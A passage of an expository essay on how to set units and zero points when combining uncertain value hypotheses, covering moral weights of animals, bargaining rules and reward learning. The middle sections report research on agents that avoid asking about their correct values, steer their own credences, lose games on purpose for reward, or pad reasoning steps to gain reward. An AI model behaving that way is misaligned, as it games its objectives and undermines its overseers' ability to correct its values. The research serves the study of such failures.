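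Ackermans also proves a condition under which one can divide the values of both options by a third quantity, Z, before averaging and still compare them correctly. It is enough that both ratios are constant within each case and that Z has the same non-zero expected value in every case. The amount in one's own envelope doesn't meet this condition, because it is larger on average when one holds the richer envelope. The total in both envelopes does meet it, and since each envelope holds either a third or two thirds of that total, neither is better.

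Tomasik gives a version of the elephant case in which only facts are uncertain, and the choice is between creating one happy human or two happy elephants for a minute. A single utility function counts the neurons firing each second in certain pleasure centres. Scientists have measured the figure for the human as 1, but the figure for the two elephants is equally likely to be 1/2 or 2. The human passes Ackermans's test as a unit because its value is 1 either way, while the elephants fail because their value varies. The elephants' expected value is 1.25 and the human's is 1, so the elephants are the better choice.

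Even for factual quantities, knowing only their possible ratios may not be enough to tell which option is better. Shiller (2024), in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, imagines learning that a donation to one charity does either ten times or half as much good as a donation to another, with equal probability. If the first charity certainly helps 10 people per donation, the second helps either 1 or 20, for an average of 10.5, and is slightly better. If instead the second certainly helps 10, the first helps either 100 or 5, for an average of 52.5, and is far better. But how many people each charity helps is a matter of fact, which a donor could find out.

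Tomasik's other version of the case uses the same numbers for two utility functions. Under one, a human is worth 1 and two elephants 1/2, and under the other a human is worth 1 and two elephants 2. The average again appears to favour the elephants, by 1.25 to 1. But multiplying the first function by 1,000 doesn't change the preferences it represents, and the average then favours the human, by 500.5 to 251. Ackermans's test doesn't help here, because it requires knowing whether a human is worth the same amount under both functions. That would take an intertheoretic comparison, a claim about how value under one theory compares with value under another, and we don't have one.

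Tomasik concludes that this version has no solution. Averaging over uncertainty about facts is fine, but an average over moral weights depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Tomasik prefers to imagine a parliament in which factions holding the different views bargain over resources.

### One's own experience as the unit

In the comments under Garrabrant's answer, cousin_it proposed asking how much money one would pay to save a human life under each hypothesis. Garrabrant replied that this just normalises on the dollar, and that one could equally ask how many chickens one would kill. cousin_it answered that the real unit was effort, and eventually one's own pleasure and pain, which a person feels directly, unlike a number of dead chickens.

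Shiller and Michael St. Jules have both developed this idea to defend estimates of animals' moral weights by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. Its Moral Weights Project compares how much welfare different species are capable of. Shiller argues that the project largely avoids Tomasik's problem because it assumes one moral theory, hedonism, on which only pleasure and pain matter. On this view, the project's uncertainty is about a factual question, namely which physical and behavioural signs, such as brain size or avoidance of harm, indicate how strongly an animal can feel.

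The project gives human welfare capacity the value 1 and non-existence the value 0 throughout. Shiller justifies this by arguing that people know first-hand how good and bad their own experiences are. A pricked finger hurts just as much whatever the true relation between neurons and pain, and learning how much chickens suffer would not make a migraine any better or worse. If that is right, helping the elephants has the higher expected value in Tomasik's original case, because their value is the one that varies.

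Michael St. Jules (2024), in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, compares learning that chickens have feelings similar to ours with discovering that ice is water. Someone who valued water would learn that there was more of it in the world than they had thought, but would have no reason to value a glass of liquid water any less. In the same way, theories of consciousness try to explain feelings that people already have and care about, so finding similar feelings in chickens adds to the total without changing the value of human feelings.

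St. Jules applies this to a problem that Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy raised in 2018. Suppose a chicken is equally likely to be worth 1% of a human or nothing. If a human's value is the unit, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a human on average, so helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 humans, but helping 100,000 chickens is worse. If a chicken's value is the unit, a human is equally likely to be worth 100 chickens or infinitely many. The average is then infinite, so helping humans is always better. St. Jules objects that something that may be worth nothing cannot serve as the unit.

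Both arguments work only if the uncertainty is about facts. Shiller reports that Tomasik and the researcher Carl Shulman think "suffering" is partly an evaluative word, so deciding which brain states count as suffering is a value judgement. Shiller finds this more plausible for insects than for chickens. St. Jules admits a second difficulty, that a human life supplies more than one possible unit. A person may give equal credence to a pain mattering twice as much as the frustration of a wish and to it mattering half as much. Whichever of the two is counted as one unit, the other then has an expected value of 5/4. St. Jules suggests doing the calculation separately for each reference point. Where nobody can say how the reference points compare, a method that needs no common unit, such as a parliament, would have to settle the differences.

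### The alien's calculation

A commenter on Shiller's post tested the proposal with a human and an alien, both in danger, where a rescuer can save only one. In the example, moral worth is proportional to the number of neurons. A human rescuer thinks there is a 50% chance that the alien has as many neurons as a human, a 25% chance that it has a tenth as many and a 25% chance that it has ten times as many. The alien's expected number of neurons is 3.025 times a human's, so the rescuer saves the alien. An alien rescuer with the same uncertainty about humans saves the human. The commenter thought this plainly wrong, because the situation is symmetrical and each rescuer should save whoever is closer.

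Shiller replied that the two rescuers have different evidence, because each knows only its own kind of experience first-hand. St. Jules also accepts the disagreement and notes that the two sides could trade, each agreeing to look after its own kind.

Another objection is that this behaviour makes someone lose money predictably. Suppose a person who has lost all memory of pleasure and pain must decide whether to benefit humans or aliens. Knowing nothing about either, the person is indifferent and accepts a penny to choose humans. The person then feels a human pain, takes it as the unit, concludes that aliens matter more on average, and pays two pennies to switch, for a net loss of one penny. St. Jules answered that no human is in this position, since people form their idea of welfare from experiences they have already had.

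Shiller's fuller answer is that the story needs strange starting beliefs, because however strong the person's pain turns out to be, the alien's must still be equally likely to be half or twice as strong. A small example shows why this is hard to arrange. Suppose the strengths of human and alien pain (human first) are equally likely to be 1 and 2, 2 and 1, 2 and 4, or 4 and 2. A human whose pain has strength 2 should expect the alien's to be 2.5 on average, and so should save the alien. A human whose pain has strength 4 knows that the alien's is 2, and should save the human. Before anyone feels anything, both pains have an expected strength of 2.25, so neither side has an advantage.

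This resolves the paradox, but only by using a scale on which 1, 2 and 4 mean the same for both species. Nobody can know just from feeling a pain whether it is a 2 or a 4 on that scale. One commenter on St. Jules's post illustrated this with a robot that has no feelings. The robot might learn from interviews that breaking an arm is ten times as bad as stubbing a toe, but it would learn nothing useful from being told that stubbing a toe scores −1 rather than −0.001. The commenter argued that theories of welfare likewise predict how experiences compare with one another, but not how much any of them matters in absolute terms. Anyone who averages across theories must therefore also specify how much human welfare there is under one theory relative to another.

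Fixing the human at 1 assumes that human welfare is the same under every theory. If instead a human mattered four times as much under Tomasik's neuron hypothesis as under the equal-count one, the calculation would favour the human by 5 to 4. St. Jules has a good reason for assuming equality when the theories are rival explanations of the same felt pain. That reason is much weaker when the theories disagree about what is valuable, and an agent that feels nothing cannot use it. St. Jules suggests that such an AI could use a parliament or another method that doesn't require common units.

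### Averaging over the unit

An agent who is uncertain about the right unit might average over the possibilities, as with any other unknown quantity. The diner has credence 0.7 that meat is fine and 0.3 that it is wrong, and might think k is equally likely to be 1 or 5. The average is 3, so the salad scores 0.9 and the burger 0.7.

But k expresses a burger's wrongness in units of a salad's dullness, and the diner could equally use the wrongness as the unit. The dullness then equals either 1 or 1/5, for an average of 0.6. The burger scores 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and the salad scores 0.3, so the diner orders the burger.

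Each possible value of k gives the diner a complete mixture with its own ranking of lunches and gambles, but that ranking does not determine the mixture's unit. Averaging k adds the mixtures using one set of units, while averaging 1/k uses another, in which the mixture for k = 5 counts only a fifth as much. The diner therefore needs a further number to compare the two mixtures. If that number is also uncertain, averaging it requires yet another, and so on. This ends only when the diner accepts some comparison without averaging over alternatives. The diner needs no further number if k stands for a fact measured on a scale the diner already has, such as the number of animals that die for each burger.

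### The geometric mean

The geometric mean avoids the reversal. For two equally likely ratios, it is the square root of their product. With unequal credences, it is the product of the ratios, each raised to the power of its credence. Inverting the ratios always inverts their geometric mean, but not always their ordinary average, so the choice of anchor makes no difference to the geometric mean. The elephants and the human tie, because the square root of 2 × 1/2 is 1. In Garrabrant's case, a human is worth 1,000 chickens on either scale.

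Economists know the currency version of the reversal as Siegel's paradox. An investor changing euros into dollars and another changing dollars into euros cannot both use the average future rate as the price of a contract. *Future exchange rates and Siegel's paradox* (2018) proves that only the geometric mean satisfies a set of axioms presented as natural for this problem. Bruns and Davies (2022) also report a geometric mean, alongside a median, in *Moral Weights of Animals, Considering Viewpoint Uncertainty*. They weight each theory by an informal estimate of how common it is in the literature.

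A commenter on St. Jules's post proposed the same method, taking the geometric mean, for chickens. Suppose we give credence 1/12 to a human being worth 389 chickens (the ratio of their neuron counts) and 11/12 to a human being worth about 3. Averaging with the chicken as the unit makes a chicken worth 0.028 of a human, while averaging with the human as the unit makes it worth 0.305. The geometric mean gives 0.223 either way. The commenter added that geometric means of people's forecasts had outperformed ordinary averages on the forecasting site Metaculus. St. Jules called the method unprincipled because it does not maximise expected value. The forecasting record is also weak support, because moral weights can't be scored against outcomes the way forecasts can.

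Taking a geometric mean treats two goods symmetrically, but it does not guarantee sensible answers about combinations of them. In Garrabrant's case, saving one human and 1,000 chickens together is worth 1,001 humans if the lives are equal and 1.001 humans if a human is worth a million chickens. The geometric mean is about 31.7 humans. But the same method applied to single lives makes 1,000 chickens worth one human, so the combination should be worth two humans. The credences also do not determine whether the agent should average the values of individual lives or of whole outcomes.

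If any hypothesis with positive credence assigns no value to a chicken, the geometric mean is zero, whatever value the other hypotheses assign. St. Jules therefore notes that one would have to set aside the zero-value hypotheses before taking the mean.

The method also needs each function to have a meaningful zero, as does the rule Demski mentioned, which multiplies utilities together. The elephant calculation gave 0 to the outcome in which nobody is spared. Adding 1 to every utility under the equal-count hypothesis would make no difference in an ordinary mixture, but here it lowers the elephants' value relative to the human's under that hypothesis from 2 to 3/2. The geometric mean drops from 1 to about 0.87, so the method now favours the human instead of giving a tie.

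## Does the zero point matter too?

Adding 1 to every utility under the equal-count hypothesis changed the geometric mean's ranking of the options in the elephant example. It would not have changed the ranking under an ordinary mixture, because the added constant raises every option's score by the same amount. An ordinary mixture therefore requires choosing a unit for each hypothesis's utility function, but not a zero point.

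This holds only if each credence is the same whichever option the agent takes. Write cᵢ(A) for the credence the agent expects to have in hypothesis i after choosing option A, and bᵢ for the constant added to that hypothesis's utility function. The added constants then change A's lead over B by

[c₁(A) − c₁(B)]b₁ + … + [cₙ(A) − cₙ(B)]bₙ

If the agent's choice doesn't affect its credences, every bracket is zero. The total is also zero if all the constants are equal, because the credences add up to one after either choice. So the constants can affect the comparison between choices only when the agent can shift its credences and the hypotheses have different constants.

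### Steering towards a convenient hypothesis

Suppose an agent can make itself certain of either of two hypotheses, and the highest utility it can get is 1 under each. It has no reason to favour either hypothesis. Adding 10 to every utility under the second hypothesis doesn't change anyone's preferences, but the agent can now get 11 by making itself certain of the second hypothesis and only 1 by making itself certain of the first.

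In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong analyses an agent with credence 1/2 that only cakes are valuable and credence 1/2 that only deaths are. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which hypothesis is right. It already knows the answer would be "cake". If it asks, it will bake a cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, its credences stay at 1/2, so it causes three deaths and scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The agent therefore doesn't ask. But adding 2 to every utility under the cake hypothesis raises the score for asking to 3 and the score for not asking to only 2.5, so the agent now asks.

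In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) trained agents on a small grid with the same problem. An agent gets 10 for reaching some money if banking is its correct career, or 1 for reaching a stethoscope if medicine is, and it loses 0.1 per move. It finds out which career is correct by visiting a parent, and in one version it knows that both parents would say "doctor". Going straight for the money without asking scores 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, while asking the nearer parent and then fetching the stethoscope scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The trained agents didn't ask. If every outcome under the medicine hypothesis were worth 10 more, the scores would be 9.9 and 10.7, so asking would score higher.

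A simpler case in the same paper isolates the effect of the zero point. The banking function gives 10 and the medicine function gives 1 whatever the agent does, except that asking the mother lowers both by 1. The mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", so asking the mother scores 9 on the banking function and asking the father scores 1 on the medicine function. The agent therefore asks the mother, even though asking the father is better under both functions. Subtracting 9 from the banking function would change the scores to 0 and 1, and the agent would ask the father.

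Armstrong's first condition for avoiding this is "conservation of expected ethics". For every act, the credence the agent expects to have in each hypothesis afterwards must equal its credence now. The agent can still learn, since a credence of 1/2 may go to 0 or 1 as long as the agent considers the two equally likely. Under this condition all the brackets in the formula are zero, so added constants cancel again.

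Some incentives to manipulate remain. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that will play chess as white or black, depending on a coin toss, and is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if its opponent wins instead. It still has a 50% chance of wanting each colour to win, so the condition holds. Losing on purpose is easier than winning, so the agent makes the switch. No choice of zero would prevent this, because a constant added to either reward function changes the expected reward by half its value whether or not the agent switches.

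Armstrong therefore proposes a stronger condition, which must hold given any fact h:

expected credence in u, given h and act a = current credence in u, given h

The chess agent violates the stronger condition. If the coin will give the agent white, the switch changes the probability that the agent should want white to win from 1 to 0. An agent that meets the condition can't expect to gain by manipulating its own values. Armstrong admits that it is unclear how to build such an agent, and that the condition may be too strong to be useful.

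Another remedy in the 2020 paper is to make the correct reward function depend on something the agent can't change. If an agent is told to maximise whatever reward is written in an envelope an hour from now, it can write its own. It gains nothing by doing so if its instructions refer to what would have been in the envelope had nobody switched it on. On the grid, when the correct career was defined as whatever the mother would have said, the agent went straight to the stethoscope and scored 0.9. By the same standard, the agent that avoided asking scored −0.1.

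Armstrong's "indifferent" agent does without a mixture. It maximises one utility function, u, until it receives a signal to switch to another, v. After the switch it maximises

v − E(v | switch) + E(u | no switch)

plus constants left over from earlier switches. The second term subtracts the value of v that the agent expected to achieve after switching. The third adds the value of u that it would have expected if something had blocked the signal. In the example with 11 and 1, switching to the second function is worth 11 − 11 + 1 = 1 on average, the same as not switching. The compensation also removes any advantage from giving v a larger unit. But the agent has no desire to learn its correct values, and Armstrong notes that it would give up anything it will value later for a tiny gain by its present values. The method makes an agent willing to accept new values, which is a different achievement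 from weighing several uncertain ones at once.

### Worst cases and products

Even with fixed credences, adding a constant to one utility function can change the agent's choice if the agent doesn't use a weighted sum. Suppose options A and B have utilities of 3 and 1 under one hypothesis, and 0 and 2 under another. A cautious agent might choose the option whose lowest utility is highest. The lowest is 0 for A and 1 for B, so it chooses B. Adding 5 to the second function makes its values 5 and 7. The lowest utility is now 3 for A and still 1 for B, so the agent chooses A. With equal credences, a weighted sum ties the two options both before and after the change.

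The worst-case rule depends on whether a 3 under one hypothesis is better or worse than a 5 under the other, a comparison that a mixture doesn't require. This problem arises in training language models, where a reward model scores responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) explain in *Helping or Herding?* that training on pairs of responses determines only the difference between their scores, so all of a model's scores for a given prompt can be shifted by any constant. Averaging several models' scores still gives a meaningful ranking, but taking the minimum or median does not. They therefore added a small penalty during training that pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero, which puts the zero roughly midway between the preferred response and the rejected one.

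Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, faced the same difficulty with a robot unsure what its designer wanted. The designer writes a reward function for maps of grass and dirt, forgetting that lava exists. The robot works out which true reward functions could have led the designer to write this one, then chooses the path with the best worst-case reward. They point out that if one of two actions gets 0 under every candidate function, the robot will choose it unless every candidate ranks the other action higher.

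If option B is set to 0 under both hypotheses, option A is worth 2 under the first and −2 under the second. A's worst case is then −2, so the agent chooses B. If A is set to 0 under both instead, B's worst case is −2 and the agent chooses A. The option set to 0 therefore acts as a default, which the agent leaves only when some alternative is better under every hypothesis.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three zeros. If the zero is the robot's starting state, the robot stays put, or tries to, when it is very uncertain. If the zero is the average features of the path that the designer's function favours on the training maps, the robot falls back on familiar behaviour. The third zero is a kind of average over all possible paths, with more weight on those with higher reward. It roughly corrects for how much reward each function makes available. The training average worked best in a preliminary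 test. They thought this was because the test maps resembled the training maps, and they expected the best choice to vary with the situation.

Products of utilities, such as the rule Demski mentioned, have a similar problem. With the original numbers for A and B, multiplying the utilities gives 0 and 2, so B wins. Adding 5 to the second function changes the products to 15 and 7, so A wins. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends a product partly because it removes the need to tune the rewards' relative scales. The product still depends on where each function's zero is set, which *Policy Aggregation* (2024) counts as a shortcoming.

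Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, put the zero into the rule explicitly. They treat moral theories as if they were bargaining, and choose the option with the highest value of

[u₁(x) − d₁]^c₁ × … × [uₙ(x) − dₙ]^cₙ

where dᵢ is the utility under theory i if bargaining fails. Adding a constant to uᵢ adds the same constant to dᵢ, so it cancels, and the units don't matter in a product. The rule needs no comparison between theories, but someone has to choose the disagreement point, d.

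In one of their examples, a funder has four grant applications. The first number for each is its value if all sentient animals count, and the second is its value if only humans do. Cash transfers are worth (10, 10), leaflets promoting veganism (20, 0), eradicating a disease (15, 9), and a painful and badly planned experiment on rats (−50, 0). The table shows what the rule selects if the funder has equal credence in the two views and may also choose by lottery.

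| Disagreement point | Its utilities | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Worst utility among all four applications | (−50, 0) | Cash transfers |
| Worst utility among the efficient applications | (10, 0) | Disease |
| No grant, if worth 0 under both theories | (0, 0) | Disease |
| Even chance of each theory's favourite | (15, 5) | Lottery: 7/9 disease, 2/9 leaflets |

The rat experiment is worse than the disease programme under both theories, so nobody would fund it. But if the zero is set at the worst utility among all the applications, receiving the rat application switches the grant from the disease programme to cash transfers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take such effects as a reason to use only efficient options when setting the zero.

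### When lengths and populations vary

Many AI agents receive a reward at every step and maximise the total. Adding a constant c to each reward adds cT to the total for a path of T steps. If every path has the same length, this doesn't change how the paths rank. Otherwise, a positive constant favours longer paths and a negative one favours shorter paths.

This changes the agent's preferences, unlike adding a constant to a whole path's utility. Anyone who knows how a person ranks paths of different lengths can therefore work out the right constant per step, but the evidence often isn't enough to determine it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows that a common method of learning rewards, which assumes that people compare the total rewards of short clips of behaviour, can't generally determine the constant when tasks vary in length. Researchers often avoid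 the problem by making every task the same length. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes another solution, which is to treat a finished task as continuing for ever with a reward of 0 per step and to include these steps in training.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found that many systems had such a zero that their designers had not deliberately chosen. In the systems they studied, an agent learns to imitate an expert by earning rewards for steps that a classifier mistakes for the expert's. After the task ends, the agent earns nothing. One common reward formula is never negative, so the agent can gain by prolonging the task. In a small example, the expert reaches the goal in two steps, which earns about 0.77, but going back and repeating the first step before finishing earns about 1.06. Another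 common formula is never positive, so it rewards ending early, even in tasks where the agent is supposed to stay alive. Kostrikov and colleagues solved this by also learning the reward for having finished from the expert's demonstrations.

Language models that reason in steps have the same problem. When *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) rewarded a model for each sentence that was faithful to its source, the model added sentences that were correct but gave no new information. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes the opposite failure, in which subtracting an average reward at each step penalised answers with more steps, until the model put all its reasoning into one enormous step. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), zero has a clearer meaning, because a step earns nothing unless it makes the model more confident of the correct answer than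 any previous step did.

The zero point also matters when the number of people can vary. Suppose we judge outcomes by total welfare and compare ten people with a welfare of 5 each to twelve people with a welfare of 4 each. The totals are 50 and 48, so the smaller population is better. Adding 2 to each person's welfare makes the totals 70 and 72, so the larger population is better. Two hypotheses that differ only in their zero point can therefore agree about every choice affecting a fixed group of people but disagree about whether one more life would make the world better.

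### Choosing a zero

Inaction is a natural zero point for a robot standing still, since doing nothing means staying where it is. For a car at full speed, braking, holding the wheel steady and switching off the controls could each count as doing nothing, and they have different results. Using inaction as the zero point also favors it over the alternatives. If one moral theory ranks inaction above everything else, no alternative can improve on it under every theory, so neither the worst-case rule nor the bargaining rule can recommend one.

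The status quo differs from the outcome of doing nothing whenever the world is changing. For example, doing nothing about a house fire does not preserve the house. If the agent can't maintain the status quo, every available option may be worse than it under some hypothesis, which leaves the bargaining rule with no acceptable option. Using the status quo as the zero also favours whichever hypothesis it already satisfies. Suppose a donor has equal credence in two theories, one valuing only money spent on poverty and the other only money spent on animals. With a zero at no spending on either, the bargaining rule splits the budget evenly. If 40% is already committed to poverty and the rest is unspent, using this as the zero gives poverty its 40% plus half of the remainder, or 70% in total.

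A random policy, which some formulas also use to set the unit, requires a probability for each possible act. If every act has the same probability, the result depends on how the acts are listed. With a burger and a salad on the menu, the chance of a burger is one half, but listing a nearly identical second burger raises it to two thirds. Giving each theory's top-ranked option a probability equal to the credence in that theory avoids this problem. However, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that the result is undefined if one theory has two options tied for first and another does not.

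Formulas for the unit often also use the worst outcome, which exists only if the utility function has a lowest value. A theory on which suffering can always get worse has no worst outcome. Taking the zero from the outcomes available in a particular choice solves this, but then a terrible option that nobody would take can change the decision, as the rat experiment did.

Non-existence may seem a less arbitrary zero point, and the Moral Weights Project uses it for welfare. Using it for a person assumes that a life can be better or worse than no life, which philosophers dispute. Using it for a whole world gives an empty universe the value 0 under every hypothesis. This suits the paperclip and staple functions, since an empty universe contains no paperclips or staples. But if only suffering matters, no outcome is better than an empty universe, so the bargaining rule could never improve on it.

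Even an agreed zero leaves the unit open, since doubling the value of every staple keeps an empty universe at 0.

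## Can a learning agent discover the right units from evidence?

An agent that is unsure about its values can keep learning about them. Fallenstein and Stiennon point out that society is different, because when its members have conflicting interests, no discovery would reveal which of them is "right". However, an agent that learns by watching what people choose won't discover the right units, because a hypothesis predicts the same choices whatever its unit.

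### Why the data do not depend on the unit

Bayes' rule tells an agent how to revise its credences in two value hypotheses after observing some data:

new odds = prior odds × (probability of the data under hypothesis 1 / probability of the data under hypothesis 2)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose an AI watches a person choose between gambles, and each hypothesis predicts that the person will take the one with the higher expected utility. Changing a hypothesis's unit or zero point doesn't change these predictions, so it doesn't change the likelihood ratio.

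For example, one AI might count a staple as 1 and another as 1,000. Both expect a staple lover to choose an even chance of five staples or none over two staples for certain. If they start with the same credences, then after watching a million such choices they will still agree on the probability of the staple hypothesis but differ by a factor of 1,000 in the effective weight they give it.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues group together reward functions that would all produce the same data. No amount of that data can distinguish two functions in the same group. This ambiguity is often harmless. Someone who only wants the best policy for a single reward function can ignore its scale, but the scale matters when several functions are combined in a weighted sum.

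Another ambiguity cancels even in a mixture. "Potential shaping" adds a reward for entering each state and a penalty for leaving it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a theorem that behaviour cannot reveal whether a reward function includes these terms, however rich the data. Over an endless path with discounted rewards, the terms cancel except for an amount that depends on the starting state. That amount is the same for every policy, so, like a zero point, it does not affect how a mixture with fixed credences ranks policies.

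*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) calls ambiguity about the reward function the primary obstacle to using reward learning for more than imitation and reward design. Ambiguity ordinarily concerns a fact that the data happen not to reveal. But when an AI is learning another agent's utility function, the case that worried Fallenstein and Stiennon most, there may be no fact about the relative units. Even an AI with perfectly justified credences would then have to choose the effective weights on some other basis.

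### Choices reveal only a product

Economists met the same problem when they tried to infer people's beliefs from their bets. Suppose someone is equally happy to receive $100 if it rains tomorrow or $100 if it stays dry. If the money is equally useful to them in both cases, they must think the probability of rain is 1/2. But if they have a leaking roof and the money would be twice as useful when it rains, their indifference implies a probability of 1/3. This is the problem of state-dependent utility, where a state is one way the world might turn out.

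Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a short derivation. Let p(s) be the person's probability for state s and u(x) the utility of prize x. For any other positive probabilities q(s),

p(s) · u(x) = q(s) · [p(s)/q(s)] · u(x)

Both sides give every bet the same score, but the right-hand side describes someone with different beliefs, whose utilities have a different unit in each state. We can therefore infer only the product of each state's probability and unit from the person's bets, not the probability or the unit separately.

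Baccelli illustrates this with an example from a 1990 paper by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in which the exchange rate between two currencies depends on the state. Suppose a pound will be worth one dollar if a treaty passes and 50 cents if it fails, and a trader is indifferent between getting £1 if it passes and getting £1 if it fails. An observer who assumes that pounds have a constant value infers that the treaty has a 1/2 chance of passing. The trader must also be indifferent between getting $1 if it passes and getting 50 cents if it fails, so an observer who assumes that dollars have a constant value infers a chance of 1/3. We can't tell from the trader's bets which observer is right.

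A value hypothesis such as "eating meat is wrong" can take the place of a state such as "it rains". Watching the diner then reveals only the effective weights, which is a problem for an assistant that wants to combine the diner's values with its own, better-informed credences. If the diner is indifferent between the burger and the salad, they may have credence 0.3 that eating meat is wrong and a scale factor k of 7/3, or credence 0.01 and a k of 99. An assistant with credence 0.1 would order the burger in the first case, where the burger scores 0.9 and the salad 0.23, and the salad in the second, where the salad scores 9.9 and the burger 0.9.

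Drèze (2018) mentions a similar difficulty in medicine, where people often say that decisions should reflect the doctor's probabilities and the patient's utilities.

### What extra data restore the units

Drèze describes two ways to separate probabilities from units, both using choices made under changed probabilities. In the example, a sailor about to cross the Atlantic may meet no storm, a storm that does minor damage, or a storm that breaks the mast. Bets on these three states reveal only the product of each state's probability and its unit.

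One way is to use new information whose probability is already known. Suppose the weather office gives the storm an even chance of heading north, into the sailor's path, or west, and tomorrow's report will settle which. Suppose also that the sailor values $100 if the storm heads north as much as $300 if it heads west. Since the probabilities are equal, for small sums a dollar must be worth three times as much to the sailor if the storm heads north.

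The other way uses actions that change the probabilities. Taking on a volunteer crew makes a broken mast less likely if the storm comes. If swapping one bet for another is worth the same to the sailor with or without the crew, the swap must be worth the same whether or not the mast breaks. This links the units of the two storm states. The forecast and the crew together are enough to fix all three units, though neither is enough alone. In general, fixing the units requires as many independent sets of probabilities as there are states. Baccelli adds that the utilities must not otherwise depend on the action.

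*An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1980) uses hypothetical choices instead. Suppose a football fan would watch a game at the stadium rather than on television only if the forecast chance of rain were below 10%. At exactly 10%, the fan is indifferent, so avoiding the stadium in the rain must be worth nine times as much as being there when it is dry. If the fan is also indifferent before hearing any forecast, the fan's own probability of rain must be 10%.

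Their theorem generalises this. Preferences over lotteries with stated probabilities for the states give a utility function u(x, s) with comparable units across states. Preferences over ordinary acts give another function, which includes the person's own probabilities. If the two sets of preferences agree within each state, the second function is c(s)u(x, s) plus a constant that may differ between states. Dividing each c(s) by the sum of c(s) over all states gives the person's probabilities, which are unique if the person cares which prize they get in every state.

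Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, require only preferences under a single hypothetical set of probabilities. But *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points out that this set is arbitrary, so the 1983 method, unlike Karni and Schmeidler's, does not guarantee a unique answer.

All these methods recover units that the decision-maker already has. The sailor already cares more about money in a storm, and the fan knows how unpleasant a wet stadium is. An agent deciding how to weigh paperclips against staples has no such preferences to uncover, unless it gets them from people who can say how they would choose between the hypotheses. The agent could change the probabilities through its actions only by influencing which values are correct, which Armstrong's conditions aim to prevent.

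### How much evidence outweighs a wrong unit

Evidence can still reduce the harm from a wrong unit by changing the credences. The ratio of two hypotheses' effective weights is

effective odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio × unit ratio

If the unit for staples is 1,000 times too large, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in favour of paperclips exactly offsets this. Ten independent observations, each twice as likely under the paperclip hypothesis, are enough, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

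Real observations rarely all favour the same hypothesis. Suppose each one has a two in three chance of favouring the true hypothesis and a one in three chance of favouring the false one, by 2 to 1 in either case. A misleading observation cancels a correct one, so on average the true hypothesis gains one net observation for every three the agent makes.

| Error in the unit | Net 2-to-1 observations needed | Average number the agent must make |
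|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4 | 12 |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 times | 20 | 60 |

If the list of hypotheses is finite and the data can tell them apart, the true one eventually has nearly all the effective weight, whatever the units. The number of observations needed grows only with the logarithm of the error in the units. Until the agent has made enough observations, a wrong unit can cause bad decisions, some of which may be irreversible.

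The problem is worse when the list of hypotheses is infinite. Suppose hypothesis n has a credence of 1/2ⁿ and a unit of 4ⁿ, so its effective weight is 2ⁿ. If the first hypothesis is true, ten observations that each favor it 2 to 1 over all the others reduce their weights by a factor of 1,024 relative to its own. The twelfth hypothesis and every later one still outweigh the first. However many such observations the agent makes, some later hypothesis will still outweigh the true one.

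Evidence also can't correct the unit when two hypotheses predict the same data. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives a realistic case. People comparing two AI responses may split evenly because the responses are equally good, or because one has a serious flaw that is hard to notice. The votes can therefore be the same whether people don't mind the flaw or mind it very much but can't see it. If both hypotheses predict the same votes, the likelihood ratio stays at 1 no matter how many votes the agent sees, so the prior odds and the units always determine the hypotheses' relative weight.

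Xing proves that for any scores given to the responses, some combination of attention and bias among the raters would reproduce the observed votes exactly. A Bayesian prior, a larger reward model or more votes of the same kind can't solve this problem on their own. It might help to collect votes from raters who have enough time or better tools to see the flaw, because only one of the two hypotheses predicts that their votes would change.

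Weak attention slows learning even when it doesn't stop it. In Xing's model, the number of votes needed to learn which of two responses is better grows with the inverse square of the raters' attention, so a tenth of the attention means about a hundred times as many votes.

### The value of asking

Gathering evidence may have drawbacks for the agent, such as having to interrupt someone with a question. Fallenstein and Stiennon ask when an AI should act to reduce its uncertainty about its goals, and the answer also depends on the units.

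Suppose there are two options, A and B. Under the first hypothesis A is better by Δ₁, and under the second B is better by Δ₂. The credences are c₁ and c₂, and the units are a₁ and a₂. Choosing A without asking means an expected loss of c₂a₂Δ₂ compared with choosing correctly, and choosing B means an expected loss of c₁a₁Δ₁. The agent picks the option with the smaller loss. Learning the truth first would remove that loss, so full information is worth

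the smaller of c₁a₁Δ₁ and c₂a₂Δ₂

For the diner, the expected benefit of asking is the smaller of 0.7 and 0.3k, where the unit is the dullness of a salad. Suppose asking reduces utility by 5% of what is at stake under each hypothesis, for a total expected loss of 0.05 × (0.7 + 0.3k). The diner then asks only if the smaller of 0.7 and 0.3k is more than 5% of their sum, which requires k to be between about 0.12 and 44. If k is 99, the diner orders the salad without asking, despite a credence of 0.7 that eating meat is fine.

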